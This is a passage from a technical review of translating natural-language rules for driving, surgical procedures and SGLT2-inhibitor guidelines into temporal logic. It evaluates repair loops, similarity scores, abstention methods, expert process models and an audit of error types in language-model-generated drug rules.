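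The test applied a single base rule to 50 driving instructions that GPT had written. Before any repair, 98% of the formulas failed the inclusion check. After an average of six rounds of revision, the violation rate was 0%, but this covers only the 36 tasks (72%) for which the system produced an output within 25 rounds. In the other 14, a tool crashed or hit its limits, or no formula could both express the task and obey the rule. The system never outputs a formula that has failed the check, so the violation rate had to be zero as long as the tools worked properly. The 72% completion rate is more informative.

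The 98% also sounds worse than it is. A correct translation of "go straight, then turn right" says nothing about most safety rules, so it accepts traces that break them and fails the inclusion check. There is also a much shorter way to pass, which is to join the base rule to the formula with "and". The formula φ ∧ ψ is always included in ψ, whatever φ is, and a solver then only has to determine whether the two can hold together. This wouldn't make φ a better translation, but neither does the inclusion check. (Li, Tian and Zhong report a separate figure of 88% for agreement between output and instruction.)

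All of this presupposes that the base rule is right, which Li, Tian and Zhong state as an assumption. Their own base rule shows how much depends on it. With the names shortened and the usual brackets added, it is

G((straight ∨ right) → (right → (straight → left))) → G(straight_1km ∧ arrive)

Read literally, this rule allows a trip to comply in only two ways. Either the car at some moment turns right and drives straight at the same time, without turning left, or at every moment of the trip it is both driving straight for a kilometre and arriving at its destination. It's hard to see which traffic rule this could express, so a 0% violation rate against it is little evidence of safety.

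In the paper's worked example, the repair also removes an instruction. The first version of the formula required the car to drive straight for 200 metres at some point. The repaired version requires that the car either does this eventually or never does it, which is true of every trip. A vacuity check on the whole formula wouldn't detect this, because other parts of the formula still impose requirements.

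The repaired formula also fails the inclusion check if both formulas are taken as printed. One counterexample is a trace in which the destination is on the left at the second position, as the repaired formula requires, and no other statement is ever true. This trace satisfies the repaired formula but violates the base rule, because the "if" part of the rule holds and the "then" part doesn't. The paper may misprint one of the formulas, or the tools may have compared something else. Naming is one possible cause, because the base rule uses *right_turn* and the task formula uses *right_turn_Maple_St*, and an automaton treats these as unrelated symbols. It would also treat *divide* and *transect* in the gallbladder example as unrelated if the aligner failed to match them.

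### What repair does to meaning

The weaker checks need no trusted rule, so they are easier to use in a repair loop. About 72% of the formulas Quansah and Bonnah's system produced were wrong, and they measured how many of these the checks caught. By their classification, parsing caught 8.7% of the errors, the satisfiability check caught 12.3%, and the check for formulas that are true of every trace caught 7.4%. The remaining 71.6% passed all three checks. Their overall pass rate of 86.2% suggests that the checks caught even fewer, since the 13.8% of answers that failed would amount to only about 19% of the errors.

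They examined 100 of the undetected errors by hand. In 41% an operator had the wrong scope, and in 28% the system had confused similar temporal operators, most often "until" with operators like it. Formula B contains this kind of error. Another 17% had a wrong, missing or invented symbol.

The system's repair module first tries simple edits, such as adding a bracket, and then uses a small neural network to edit the formula's structure. About a tenth of the outputs needed repair, and 87.3% of those passed the checks afterwards. But only 18.4% of the repaired formulas were equivalent to the reference, compared with 29.1% of those that had needed no repair. A formula that fails a check is probably a translation of a difficult sentence, and fixing its brackets doesn't make that sentence easier to translate. A hospital would benefit from recording which formulas a program has repaired and having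 someone read those first.

Andresel and colleagues found a similar pattern with small open models, which a hospital could run on its own computers without sending text to an outside company. Their system, LTLGuard, restricts the model to grammatical output, adds similar examples from a collection to the prompt, and returns parser errors to the model. They tested it on 70 sentences with known formulas. For the smaller of its two Mistral models, with seven billion parameters, the full system raised the share of well-formed answers from 10.0% to 92.8% and the share with the right meaning from 7.1% to 38.5%. More than half of the model's answers were therefore well-formed but had the wrong meaning.

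Most of the gain in meaning came from the examples. The best model, Qwen2.5-14B, got 50.0% right when the tool only supplied the grammar and enforced it. Parser feedback raised this to 52.8%, while examples without feedback raised it to 75.7%. (The same model got 68.5% with a plain prompt that didn't contain the grammar at all, so some of this gain only made up for the damage done by the longer prompt.)

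The examples can also determine how the model interprets an ambiguous sentence. Andresel and colleagues discuss "Whenever a and b do not hold, c holds eventually", where "a and b do not hold" could mean that both are false or that at least one is. The model used whichever reading the stored example had. Clinical exclusions contain the same ambiguity, as in "patients who do not have diabetes and hypertension". A hospital could use stored examples to fix its own conventions, but the model would then repeat an error in a single example in every similar rule.

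LTLGuard got 75.0% of a set of 36 difficult sentences right, but 15 of these sentences had templates that also occurred in its collection of examples. When Andresel and colleagues removed the overlap, the score fell to 50.0%, or 63.9% if they also accepted other plausible readings.

Newer models may benefit less from feedback. *Feedback Makes Perfect* (2026), which tested a feedback loop for STL on seven language models, reports that precise feedback makes the choice of model matter much less. It also reports that feedback stops helping once models pass a certain level of capability.

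### Biomedical sentences and the similarity score

The study closest to medicine is *Translating Biomedical Observations into Signal Temporal Logic with LLMs using Structured Feedback*, from NeurIPS 2025. Language models translate sentences from nine publications on COVID-19 into STL formulas, which can later constrain or monitor other machine learning models. A syntax check compares each formula with a grammar meant to capture how biomedical sentences express time and logic, and a similarity score estimates whether the formula's meaning matches the sentence. The model receives feedback from both. The study concludes that the formulas are semantically correct and that GPT-4o did best.

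The similarity score is the weak point. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, a vector, in such a way that texts on similar subjects get vectors that point in similar directions. The score for two vectors u and v is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

A score near 1 means that two texts are about the same things, but they can still disagree on important details. "The fever starts within three days of the cough" and "the cough starts within three days of the fever" contain the same words, and an embedding model is likely to give them a very high score. Changing "three" to "thirty" in one of them may not lower the score much either.

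Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *SCP-NL2TL*, measured how well a similarity score detects wrong formulas. They had a model translate each generated formula back into English and computed how similar the result was to the original instruction. They then measured how often the score ranked a wrong formula as more suspicious than a correct one. Random guessing would give 50% and a perfect score 100%. The similarity score reached 58.5% on both STL and LTL, but on the simplest LTL sentences it was slightly worse than guessing, at 48.0%.

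The sentences used to test the similarity score came from a general benchmark with placeholders such as "prop_1", so the score might do better on text with real medical content. But order, negation and numbers matter as much in medicine as anywhere else. A high score would not be enough to show that the COVID-19 formulas are correct, and someone would still have to compare them with the sentences they were written from.

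### Declining to answer

Most translators return a formula for every sentence, even when the formula is likely to be wrong. Wang and colleagues built a layer that can be added to any translator and either accepts the translator's formula or abstains. Their experiments cover STL, LTL and a logic for the positions of objects, but no clinical text.

The layer's score has two halves. For the first, GPT-5.2 translates the formula back into English without seeing the instruction, and GPT-5.4 rates how well this translation matches the instruction in logical structure, temporal operators, time limits and overall meaning. For the second, the translator produces five formulas for the same instruction, and a program counts how many fall outside the largest group of equivalent formulas. The two halves detect different errors. Repeating the translation can reveal guessing, because a model that is guessing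 tends to give different answers each time, but it misses errors that the model makes consistently. On STL, 37.5% of translations were incorrect even when the repeated translations agreed.

An example of a rejected formula shows what the comparison in English can find. The instruction required a condition to hold from 3 to 12 time units after a trigger. With invented clinical content, it might require oxygen saturation to stay at 92 or more from the third to the twelfth hour after the removal of a breathing tube. The reference has the form

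G(tube_out → G[3,12] SpO₂ ≥ 92)

but the translator's formula had the form

G[3,12](tube_out → SpO₂ ≥ 92)

The second formula covers only hours 3 to 12 of the record and requires good saturation only at the moment of removal. It has the same symbols and numbers as the first, and it would pass a check for grammar, satisfiability or vacuity. GPT-5.4 gave it 40 out of 100 for its time limits, and the layer withheld it.

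To decide where acceptance should stop, the method uses n translations whose correctness is already known. For each possible threshold, let k be the number of wrong formulas among these that the layer would accept. It then picks the most generous threshold for which

(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where α is the risk that the user is willing to take. With 200 known translations and α = 0.10, for example, the layer may accept at most 19 wrong ones. Wang and colleagues prove that on new sentences the probability of a formula being both wrong and accepted is then at most α on average.

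The guarantee limits wrong accepted formulas as a share of all sentences, so the error rate among accepted formulas can be higher than α. For STL, with GPT-5.2 as the translator and α = 0.10, the layer accepted 34.7% of the formulas. If 10% of all sentences lead to a wrong formula that the layer accepts, then about 29% of the accepted formulas are wrong (10 divided by 34.7). That is better than the translator's overall error rate of 48%, but a hospital would still have to read the accepted formulas before using them. On the logic of positions, with a more accurate translator that was wrong about 15% of the time, the layer accepted 88.9%. On LTL, where more than half of the translations were wrong, no threshold for the three difficulty levels together could meet α = 0.10, so the layer abstained on everything.

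The guarantee also depends on the known translations and the new sentences being interchangeable, as if drawn at random from the same set. When Wang and colleagues set the threshold on one difficulty level and tested it on another, the risk exceeded the 10% limit in all six combinations, ranging from 10.9% to 15.1%. A filter for unusual sentences brought the risk below the limit in four of them. A sepsis protocol differs from benchmark sentences much more than two levels of one benchmark differ from each other, so a hospital would need known translations of its own.

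For a risk of at most 1%, the formula above requires at least 99 known translations, and the layer must not accept any wrong ones. The 84 rules of *Lung Cancer Assistant* would not be enough, even if they all had agreed reference formulas.

### Reviewing a formula in parts

To make formulas easier for a person to read, *nl2spec* (Cosler, Hahn and colleagues, 2023) has the language model list which phrase of the sentence corresponds to which part of the formula. The user can add, delete or edit these pairs, and the model then writes a new formula using the corrected pairs. This repeats until the user approves the result.

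nl2spec was tested on 36 sentences that five experts had written to be difficult. Andresel and colleagues later tested LTLGuard on the same set. OpenAI's Codex model translated 44.4% of the sentences correctly before any human correction. With corrections, the figure rose to 86.1%, according to the results that Andresel and colleagues reproduce, but with GPT-3.5 it reached only 58.3%. The model still assembles the final formula itself, so the formula can be wrong even when its parts are correct.

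One of their examples of an ambiguous sentence is "a holds until b holds or always a holds", which can be grouped as (a U b) ∨ G a or as a U (b ∨ G a). Both formulas are equivalent to a W b. A program that compared the candidate formulas first would only have to ask the user about ambiguities that change the meaning.

*Translating Natural Language to Temporal Logics with Large Language Models* (Mendoza, Hahn and Trippel, 2024) presents SYNTHTL, a tool in which a model splits a long specification into a tree of smaller and smaller phrases and translates each phrase separately. A program, rather than the model, then combines the translations into one formula. A person checks each split and each small translation, but never has to read the complete formula.

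Mendoza and colleagues tried this on three parts of a widely used protocol for communication inside computer chips. The English specifications had 268 to 643 words, far longer than most benchmark sentences, and each took between 81 and 117 inspections. On average, the reviewer corrected 37.5% of the small translations and 12.9% of the splits. The formulas were two or three percent of the full length, and all six runs (three specifications with two models each) ended with a correct result. For comparison, they gave an idealised version of nl2spec the correct small translations from the start, but the model failed to combine them correctly in all six runs.

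This way of working should suit hospital protocols, which are long and full of nested conditions. But SYNTHTL's reviewer had two things that a hospital would lack: a correct handwritten specification to compare with, and a chip design against which the tool could test each candidate to find the parts that caused a mismatch. The closest equivalent to the chip design in a hospital would be a set of recorded operations that experts have judged correct or incorrect. These records would expose A, B and C only if they included an operation in which the surgeon stopped without getting the view.

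The reviewer must also be able to read the parts. A surgeon can tell whether "no division until the view is confirmed" is the right rule, but probably not whether the formula needs U or W. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) has models explain which part of a requirement each part of the formula comes from, and discusses a tool that draws formulas as timelines. A timeline could help with B if it shows a trace that the formula rejects. An explanation from the model that made the error might describe the intended formula rather than the one it wrote. Mendoza, Mavridou and colleagues (2026) have since tried to reduce reviewing with ARTEMIS, a system in which a model first rewrites the requirement in restricted English. A clinician could check that version without knowing logic, though "until" would still need a definition.

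## Surgical procedures: rules from manuals, experts and models

Checks such as language inclusion need a rule that someone already trusts. For an operation, that rule can come from a manual or from surgeons, and researchers have translated both kinds into temporal logic. No large language model wrote the formulas in the studies below. The one system that starts from text uses older language tools, and experts supplied the rules for the other two procedures, a hysterectomy and the endoscopic removal of early tumours. The studies therefore give no error rate for a model like Claude or GPT on surgical text, but they show what such a model would have to get right and how reliable the expert rules would be as a reference.

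### From sentences to templates

*Mapping natural language procedures descriptions to linear temporal logic templates* (Bombieri, Meli and colleagues, 2023) presents AUTOMATE, a system that turns a written description of a surgical task into LTL so that a robot can plan the task. It outputs templates, which are formulas that still contain some English phrases, such as "the point is close to first arm".

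AUTOMATE accepts only certain wordings, which the team chose by taking the most frequent patterns from a public collection of sentences from surgical textbooks and manuals. Conditions must use "if" or "in case", with "otherwise" for the alternative. Sequences must use "then" or "once", and loops "until" and "repeat". The team wrote its own test texts within these limits, so the results don't show how well the system would handle a page from a textbook.

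The translation takes four steps:

1. AUTOMATE looks for sentences about equipment and links each robot arm to its instrument, for example the third arm to the camera. A classifier based on BERT then discards sentences that contain no action, such as a description of where a flap of tissue is attached.
2. A tagger finds the verbs, and a second tool marks who does what to which object, and when or under what condition. Fixed rules pick out the main action. In "the surgeon uses first arm to reach it", they keep "reach" and drop "uses".
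3. A fixed table converts the linking words into operators. "If" becomes an implication, "then" and "once" become "next", and "until" becomes "until".
4. A programmer defines the phrases that are still in English, and the templates become an ASP program.

For example, one of the texts has the arm lift the tissue until it reaches a maximum height or a maximum force, or until the region underneath is visible. The template is

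raise(first arm, tissue) U (max_height ∨ max_force ∨ region_visible)

A fixed table is predictable. It always translates "then" as "next", so anyone who knows the table can work out how it will translate a sentence and reword the sentence if necessary. A language model accepts far more wordings, but it may translate the same word differently in two sentences.

The templates can still mislead a reader who takes them as complete formulas. The sentence "Then, the gripper grasps the tissue" becomes X grasp, which on its own means that the grasp happens in the second state of the record. The printed templates also lack the "always" operator, which students in *Little Tricky Logic* forgot most often. This omission is harmless in ASP, because a rule with a time variable applies at every step. An LTL checker given the same templates would test little more than the start of the operation.

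### What a successful plan leaves untested

The two test tasks are standard exercises for surgical robots. In peg transfer, two arms move coloured rings onto pegs of the same colour. In tissue retraction, they lift a flap of fatty tissue to expose a region beneath it. Bombieri and colleagues simulated both tasks, with 100 random starting situations each, and compared the program from the text with one an expert had written by hand. Both programs planned every peg transfer successfully. In tissue retraction, the program from the text exposed at least 70% of the region, the threshold for success, in 94% of situations, and the expert's program did so in 98%. This difference could easily be due to chance. The program from the text also needed less computing time, especially for long peg-transfer plans.

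These scores show that the robot reaches its goal, but not that the formulas are right. If AUTOMATE had dropped the maximum force from the lifting rule, the arm would sometimes pull harder than the text allows. The region would probably come into view at least as often, and the success rate might rise.

In fact, the correct template doesn't forbid this either. In English, lifting "until" a maximum force implies stopping there. In LTL it doesn't, because φ U ψ allows φ to continue after ψ. An operation in which the arm reaches the maximum force and keeps lifting therefore satisfies the template. A robot that moves only when a rule calls for it may stop anyway, but a program that uses the template to check a recording would accept the extra pulling. A safety specification needs a separate rule for that, such as

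G(max_force → ¬raise)

The peg transfer text has a different problem. It tells the robot to repeat the procedure "until all visible rings are not on the same-colored pegs", which literally means stopping when the rings are on the wrong pegs, roughly where they begin. A literal translation would have failed the test, but all 100 plans put the rings on the right pegs, so the intended goal must have been introduced at some later point.

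AUTOMATE also leaves the measurable parts of the rules to the programmer. Its templates include "maximum force is reached" without a number of newtons, and "close to first arm" without a distance. Bombieri and colleagues suggest taking such concepts from existing ontologies (formal dictionaries of a field's terms) and extending them where necessary. *Lung Cancer Assistant* had the same difficulty with "operable", but it's arguably worse here because the force limit is what protects the patient's tissue.

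Bombieri and colleagues point out that surgical texts usually describe only the standard course of a procedure and its most common variants, so even a perfect translation of these texts would be incomplete. They propose adding rules learned from recordings of real operations. The other way to learn about variants is to ask surgeons.

### How surgeons agree on a process model

A surgical process model is a diagram of which phases of an operation may follow which. A generic model covers all the acceptable ways of doing an operation, while an individual model lists what happened in one case. Baxter and Jannin (2026), in *Hallucinations and constraints*, divide generic models into normative ones, which show good or standard practice, and descriptive ones, which cover everything a surgeon could reasonably do. A surgeon who departs from a normative model may be dealing with an unusual patient,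 so a program shouldn't treat every departure as a mistake.

Researchers usually build a generic model with a Delphi study, in which they poll experts repeatedly until enough of them agree. *International expert consensus-driven surgical process model for robot-assisted hysterectomy* (Nyangoh Timoh, Galuret and colleagues, 2026) used this method to model the removal of the uterus with a surgical robot. Between November 2023 and October 2024, 35 surgeons from 10 countries took part in five rounds of polling. The resulting model has 7 phases, 34 steps and 7 valid paths through the operation. It applies to standard cases, such as patients of normal weight whose uterus is not enlarged.

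An item entered the model if at least 75% of the surgeons who responded agreed with it. If all 35 responded, 27 votes were enough, so up to eight experienced surgeons could have disagreed with a step that is now in the model. That threshold is sensible for a teaching document, but it's a weak basis for a formula that allows no exceptions.

Agreement among surgeons also depends on who is on the panel. In *Towards development and validation of an intraoperative assessment tool*, an internal panel reached 100% agreement on a list of 13 critical steps and 60 sub-steps for robotic prostate removal. When 13 outside surgeons reviewed the list, consensus after the first round was 58%. The organisers removed four sub-steps and added two branches, one of them for surgeons who approach the prostate from behind rather than from the front. If a team had relied only on its internal panel, it would have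 written rules that some competent surgeons routinely break. *ProDeM* (2023) describes a version of the Delphi method for surgical process models in which experts take part at different times and places, which should make it easier to recruit outsiders.

Recordings can show whether surgeons follow the agreed order, though the evidence is limited. *Novel workflow analysis of robot-assisted hysterectomy through objective performance indicators* plotted the steps of six operations by two experienced surgeons and found roughly similar sequences. A diagram with several paths can represent the variation between them, unlike a rule that allows only one order.

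A consensus model could also help test formulas that a language model writes. A program could check each formula against the seven valid paths, and any formula that rejects one of them is either too strict or in conflict with the experts. This test would miss formulas that are too loose, because they would accept all seven paths.

### Twenty ordering rules for a hysterectomy

Baxter and Jannin start from a simplified version of the hysterectomy model and write down rules that every path through it obeys. They use five kinds of rule:

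- A IMPLIES B: every moment with the label A also has the label B. This serves to group phases, for example to put everything on the patient's left side under one heading.
- A PRECEDES B: immediately before every block of B there is a moment of A.
- A SUCCEEDS B: immediately after every block of B there is a moment of A.
- A IS INITIAL: nothing comes before A.
- A IS FINAL: nothing comes after A.

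Six of the 20 rules are groupings, six use PRECEDES and six use SUCCEEDS. The remaining two require the first phase to be preparing the surgical scene and the last to be closing. In between, the surgeon works on both sides of the uterus. On each side, the surgical approach comes immediately before the adnexal dissection (around the ovary and fallopian tube). After both sides, the surgeon does the anterior dissection, in front of the uterus, and then the colpotomy, the cut through the vaginal wall that allows removal of the uterus.

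In LTL, A PRECEDES B is

¬B ∧ G((¬B ∧ X B) → A)

This is stricter than the Precedence pattern in Declare, which allows other events between A and B. The difference is small for whole phases, because one phase usually begins where another ends, but it can be large for single events. Under the stricter rule, the surgeon could do nothing between confirming the view of the gallbladder and dividing the duct, not even place the clips.

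An example in the paper shows how easily people lose track of such definitions. Baxter and Jannin illustrate PRECEDES with the sequence AAABBABB, which they say breaks "A PRECEDES B" because a B comes directly before an A. By their own definition, the sequence follows the rule, because each of its two blocks of B has an A immediately before it. It breaks a different rule, that A never returns once B has started.

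The full set of 20 rules also has a gap, because it accepts a hysterectomy with no work on the right side. For example, a surgeon could prepare the scene, dissect the left side, and go straight on to the anterior dissection, the colpotomy and closing. This sequence vacuously satisfies every rule about the right side, because no right-side phase occurs, and the left side alone satisfies the rules about both sides together. Baxter and Jannin don't claim that their list is complete, and they acknowledge that their method can't enforce a rule that a given phase must occur.

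### Enforcing the rules on a program's output

These rules are meant to improve phase recognition, in which a program watches an operation and labels each moment with a phase. They restrict the program's labels, not the surgeon. If the program reports closing and then more dissection, Baxter and Jannin propose counting this as a hallucination, because it breaks the basic order of the operation. A phase marked as starting a few seconds too late, for instance, would be an ordinary error.

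An ordinary recogniser picks the most probable label for each moment separately. The constrained version looks for the best whole sequence. If s_t(y) is the recogniser's score for label y at moment t, it chooses the labels y₁, y₂, … that maximise

Σ_t s_t(y_t)

among all sequences in which the rules allow every neighbouring pair of labels. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the recogniser gives one moment a 50% chance of being closing and 40% of being dissection, and gives the next moment a 90% chance of being dissection. Moment by moment, the result is closing followed by dissection, which is forbidden. The constrained version labels both moments as dissection, the most probable sequence that the rules permit.

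Baxter and Jannin tested this on simulated operations, half beginning on the left side and half on the right. Phase durations came from four real hysterectomies that one expert surgeon had annotated. Instead of video, each moment had 16 random numbers whose distribution depended on the phase, with added noise. They trained a small neural network on 100 such operations, used it to label another 100, and ran the whole experiment 25 times. The table gives the average accuracy and number of errors. A "split" error means that a phase occurs in more than one block.

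| Rules at application time | Accuracy, trained without rules | Ordering errors | Split errors | Accuracy, trained with rules | Ordering errors | Split errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 9.7 | 7.3 | 48.6% | 11.8 | 9.7 |
| Simplified process model | 62.9% | 0 | 0.5 | 61.3% | 0 | 2.2 |
| True order of that operation | 64.5% | 0 | 0 | 67.6% | 0 | 0 |

For the network trained without rules, enforcing the process model afterwards raised accuracy by 7.5 points and removed all ordering errors. The paper reports a gain of about 10%, which would match the average over both ways of training. The absence of ordering errors follows from the method, as AutoSafeLTL's violation rate does. The drop in split errors from 7.3 to 0.5 is more informative because no rule prohibited them.

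With the rules enforced, the network still mislabeled 37% of moments. Even when given the exact order of the phases, it mislabeled about a third. Phases can be in the right order but at the wrong times, so following the rules is only a small part of labeling a procedure correctly.

A network trained with the rules scored 48.6% once they were removed, against 55.4% for one trained without them. Baxter and Jannin think the first network didn't learn the order of the phases because the final step already handled it. If developers can add rules to a finished network, they can also correct a wrong rule without retraining the network.

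The experiment provides little evidence about real operations, because the simulated ones came from the same diagram as the rules, so every rule was true of every test case. Baxter and Jannin acknowledge this and call the simulation a verification of the method, not a validation. By this they mean that it shows the method works as designed, but not that it helps with real surgery. They add that real data may contain annotation errors, or operations that the process model wrongly excludes.

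### Rules as a penalty in training

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CPKD*, used real videos and a softer kind of rule. Their subject is endoscopic submucosal dissection, in which a doctor removes an early tumour from the lining of the digestive tract through an endoscope. The data set has 820 videos with eight phases: preparation, estimation, marking, injection, incision, dissection, vessel treatment and clips. After discussions with endoscopists, the team settled on three rules:

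- Marking and estimation must be complete before injection, incision, dissection, vessel treatment and clips.
- Injection, incision and dissection must be complete before vessel treatment and clips.
- If any one of marking, injection, incision and dissection occurs, the other three must occur too. (The paper prints "infection" here, presumably for "incision".)

The rules play a part only while the network is learning. A program gives each formula a score f for how well the network's current predictions satisfy it. The score works like the robustness value of STL. "Not" reverses the sign, "and" takes approximately the smaller of two scores, and "or" approximately the larger. The network then receives the penalty

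log(1 + e^(−f))

which is about 0.31 for a score of 1 and 1.31 for a score of −1. This goes into the total that the network tries to minimise, along with the usual penalties for wrong labels.

The rules raised accuracy on the test videos slightly, from 87.81% to 88.88%, but the gain depended on how much weight they had. At five times the chosen weight, accuracy was 87.48%, slightly lower than without rules. Zhang and colleagues show two videos in which the rules corrected an impossible order, such as dissection after the clips, but none of their four measures counts rule violations, so it isn't clear how many remain. The finished network can still break a rule, and Baxter and Jannin note that networks trained with such penalties don't always learn the rules perfectly.

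The rules are also specific to one procedure. Zhang and colleagues tested their system on gallbladder videos too, but for those they report a version without the rule component. A language model might speed up writing the rules that each new operation needs.

### When the experts' rule is wrong

Baxter and Jannin mention in passing that their model simplifies how surgeons work. Surgeons can do parts of the anterior dissection before the adnexal dissections or between them. If a surgeon finishes the left side, does some of the anterior dissection, moves to the right side, and then completes the anterior part, this breaks two of the 20 rules. One rule requires scene preparation immediately before any work on the sides, but here anterior dissection comes immediately before the right side. The other requires colpotomy immediately after anterior dissection, but the surgeon moves to the right side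 after the first part of it.

A recogniser that enforces the rules cannot report this operation correctly, because it can only output permitted sequences. It might label the early anterior work as part of the left side. It would then score zero ordering errors even though it got the order wrong, and a surgeon reading its output would see a textbook procedure. Without the rules, the recogniser could have been right. If a hospital used the same rules to check the surgeon, it would get a false alarm.

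The simplified model could also introduce errors into formulas that a language model writes. If a repair loop like AutoSafeLTL's used the simplified model as its trusted rule, a formula that correctly allowed the surgeon to alternate would fail the inclusion check, and the language model would have to revise the formula until it prohibited a legitimate way of operating.

An exception of this kind also applies to the endoscopy rules. While discussing one of their corrected videos, Zhang and colleagues say that dissection should not follow vessel treatment "except for the multifocal case", meaning a patient with several lesions. The second rule omits this exception, so a doctor who treats the vessels at one lesion and then dissects the next would break it. The soft penalty is safer than strict enforcement here because clear evidence in the video can outweigh the rule, but this also lets some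 real errors through.

The third rule has a similar weakness. An endoscopist who marks a lesion and then decides not to remove it breaks the rule, because marking occurred and the other three phases didn't. This may never matter for a collection of completed procedures, but it would be wrong as a safety rule because, like formula C in the gallbladder example, it turns a permission into an obligation.

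Zhang and colleagues also made a slip in explaining their example formula. With P5 for incision and P7 for vessel treatment, the formula is

(¬P7) W P5

so there is no vessel treatment until an incision has occurred. The paper paraphrases this as a ban on making the incision before vessel treatment, which is the reverse. A clinician who reviewed only the English version would be judging a different rule.

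Nor does the formula fully express the second rule, which requires the incision phase to be complete before vessel treatment. The formula is satisfied as soon as one incision has occurred, and it allows more incisions after the vessels have been treated. To exclude those, one would need something like

G(P7 → G ¬P5)

These expert rules omit an exception, reverse an order and confuse "has happened" with "is complete". Language models make the same kinds of error. Baxter and Jannin warn that even a Delphi study can oversimplify if no software or machine-learning specialists take part to ask about unusual cases and hidden assumptions. They also ask who is responsible when a surgeon has good reason to depart from the plan but the program is still following its rules. They think responsibility may extend to the people who wrote the rules.

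## An expert audit of 565 generated drug rules

The most detailed figures on how often language models get clinical rules wrong come from drug treatment, not surgery. In *Neuro-Symbolic Resolution of Recommendation Conflicts in Multimorbidity Clinical Guidelines*, Xie and Du (2026) had a language model turn the advice in 12 Chinese guidelines into logical rules. An expert then checked 565 of these rules against their source text, and about one in five failed.

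The guidelines all cover SGLT2 inhibitors, drugs such as empagliflozin and dapagliflozin that make the kidneys excrete sugar. Doctors first used them for type 2 diabetes and now also prescribe them for heart failure and chronic kidney disease, so several specialist societies have written their own advice, some of which conflicts. Older guidelines often rule the drugs out when a patient's eGFR, a measure of how well the kidneys filter blood, is below 30. Newer ones set the limit at 20 or 25, or drop it for some patients. Xie and Du wanted a program that finds these conflicts, so they needed the advice written in formal logic.

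### From a sentence to a rule

DeepSeek-V3.1, a model from 2025, does the language work. Xie and Du use it as a chain of "agents", which means that the same model gets different instructions at each step:

1. An extractor sorts the content of the guidelines and keeps only advice on drugs. A recommendation has to name both a group of patients and an action, with wording such as "recommend", "consider" or "should". A separate program then groups recommendations with similar wording.
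2. The entity agent looks up each medical term in standard vocabularies, such as SNOMED CT for clinical terms and RxNorm for drugs, and attaches a code to it.
3. The predicate agent turns the terms into statements about a patient. "Type 2 diabetes" is only a name, but HAS(t2dm) is true or false. Other operators cover current drugs (ON), past events (HISTORY), laboratory values (VALUE), lengths of time (DURATION) and changes (DELTA).
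4. The rule agent joins these statements with "and", "or" and "not" and picks an action from a fixed list. For the use of a drug, the list contains *allow*, *consider*, *recommend*, *require*, *caution*, *avoid* and *contraindicate*. Other actions continue or stop a drug or change its dose.
5. Z3 compares the finished rules in pairs.

One of the rules, in slightly simplified notation, is

HAS(t2dm) ∧ HAS(ckd) ∧ 30 ≤ VALUE(egfr) ≤ 45 → RECOMMEND(SGLT2i)

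where *ckd* stands for chronic kidney disease.

The notation has no temporal operators, so a rule describes a patient at a single moment, which makes some of the guidelines' advice hard to state. Under the kidney guidelines, for example, a dip in eGFR is expected after a patient starts the drug and is not a reason to stop it if the dip is reversible. A rule for this has to connect the start of treatment, the dip and the recovery, but DELTA(egfr) gives only the size of a change. The audit therefore gives no error rate for rules about the order of events, such as the gallbladder rule.

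### What the expert found

One of the paper's two authors, who has expertise in both clinical medicine and data science, audited the rules. A rule passed only if its conditions, drug and action all had the same meaning as the source text. By this standard, 80.1% of the rules passed.

The printed figures are slightly inconsistent. Xie and Du count 111 errors, which would make the pass rate 80.4%. Their four error types have 63, 23, 14 and 9 cases, which add up to 109. The paper prints 19.6% for the type with 23 cases, but 23 is 20.7% of 111. These discrepancies are too small to affect any conclusion here.

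The table gives an invented example of each type, based on Xie and Du's descriptions and written in their notation. RISK(ascvd) is the risk of disease from narrowed arteries.

| Type of error | Cases | Faithful rule | Generated rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual loss | 63 | HAS(t2dm) ∧ RISK(ascvd) = High → RECOMMEND(SGLT2i) | RISK(ascvd) = High → RECOMMEND(SGLT2i) |
| Wrong drug entity | 23 | HAS(severe_liver_impairment) → START_LOW_DOSE(dapagliflozin) | HAS(severe_liver_impairment) → START_LOW_DOSE(empagliflozin) |
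| Distorted predicate | 14 | VALUE(egfr) < 20 → AVOID(SGLT2i) | VALUE(egfr) > 20 → AVOID(SGLT2i) |
| Wrong strength or direction | 9 | HAS(ckd) → CONSIDER(SGLT2i) | HAS(ckd) → RECOMMEND(SGLT2i) |

Contextual loss means dropping a condition that the source implies through its heading or setting. In Xie and Du's example, a recommendation appears under the heading "Treatment for T2DM" (type 2 diabetes), but the generated rule doesn't mention diabetes. The rule in the table therefore recommends an SGLT2 inhibitor to everyone at high risk, including people with type 1 diabetes, in whom these drugs can cause ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood.

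The same error can also block good care when the rule forbids a drug instead of recommending one. Suppose the advice under that heading is to avoid the drug when the eGFR is below 45. Without the diabetes condition, the rule also withholds the drug from a patient with heart failure, an eGFR of 40 and no diabetes, who might benefit from it.

A rule that names the wrong drug can omit a needed restriction and impose an unnecessary one at the same time. The generated rule in the table leaves patients with a damaged liver on the full dose of dapagliflozin and restricts empagliflozin for no reason. Xie and Du's examples include confusing one gliflozin (the class both drugs belong to) with another and failing to match a brand name to its standard entry. If the brand name isn't matched, the rule would probably never apply to a patient whose record uses the standard name, so a missing warning would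 go unnoticed.

Distorted predicates include reversed comparisons, omitted exclusions and invented conditions. The reversed comparison in the table blocks the drug for nearly everyone who could take it and gives no warning for patients whose kidneys are failing. Staff would soon notice so many false warnings, but an omitted exclusion is harder to notice because the rule still gives sensible advice for most patients. An invented condition makes a rule too narrow, so a recommendation misses patients who need the drug and a prohibition misses patients it should protect.

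The last type usually changes only the strength of the advice. A doctor who reads "recommend" instead of "consider" may prescribe the drug somewhat more readily. But some prescribing software shows a warning for "avoid" and blocks the order for "contraindicate", so confusing the two could prevent a treatment that the guideline discourages but permits. Xie and Du's definition also covers advice in the wrong direction, which would be far worse, but both of their examples are about strength.

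The audit did not grade errors by severity, so 19.9% is not the share of dangerous rules. A solver would not help find the dangerous ones, because all four generated rules in the table are well formed, satisfiable and not vacuous.

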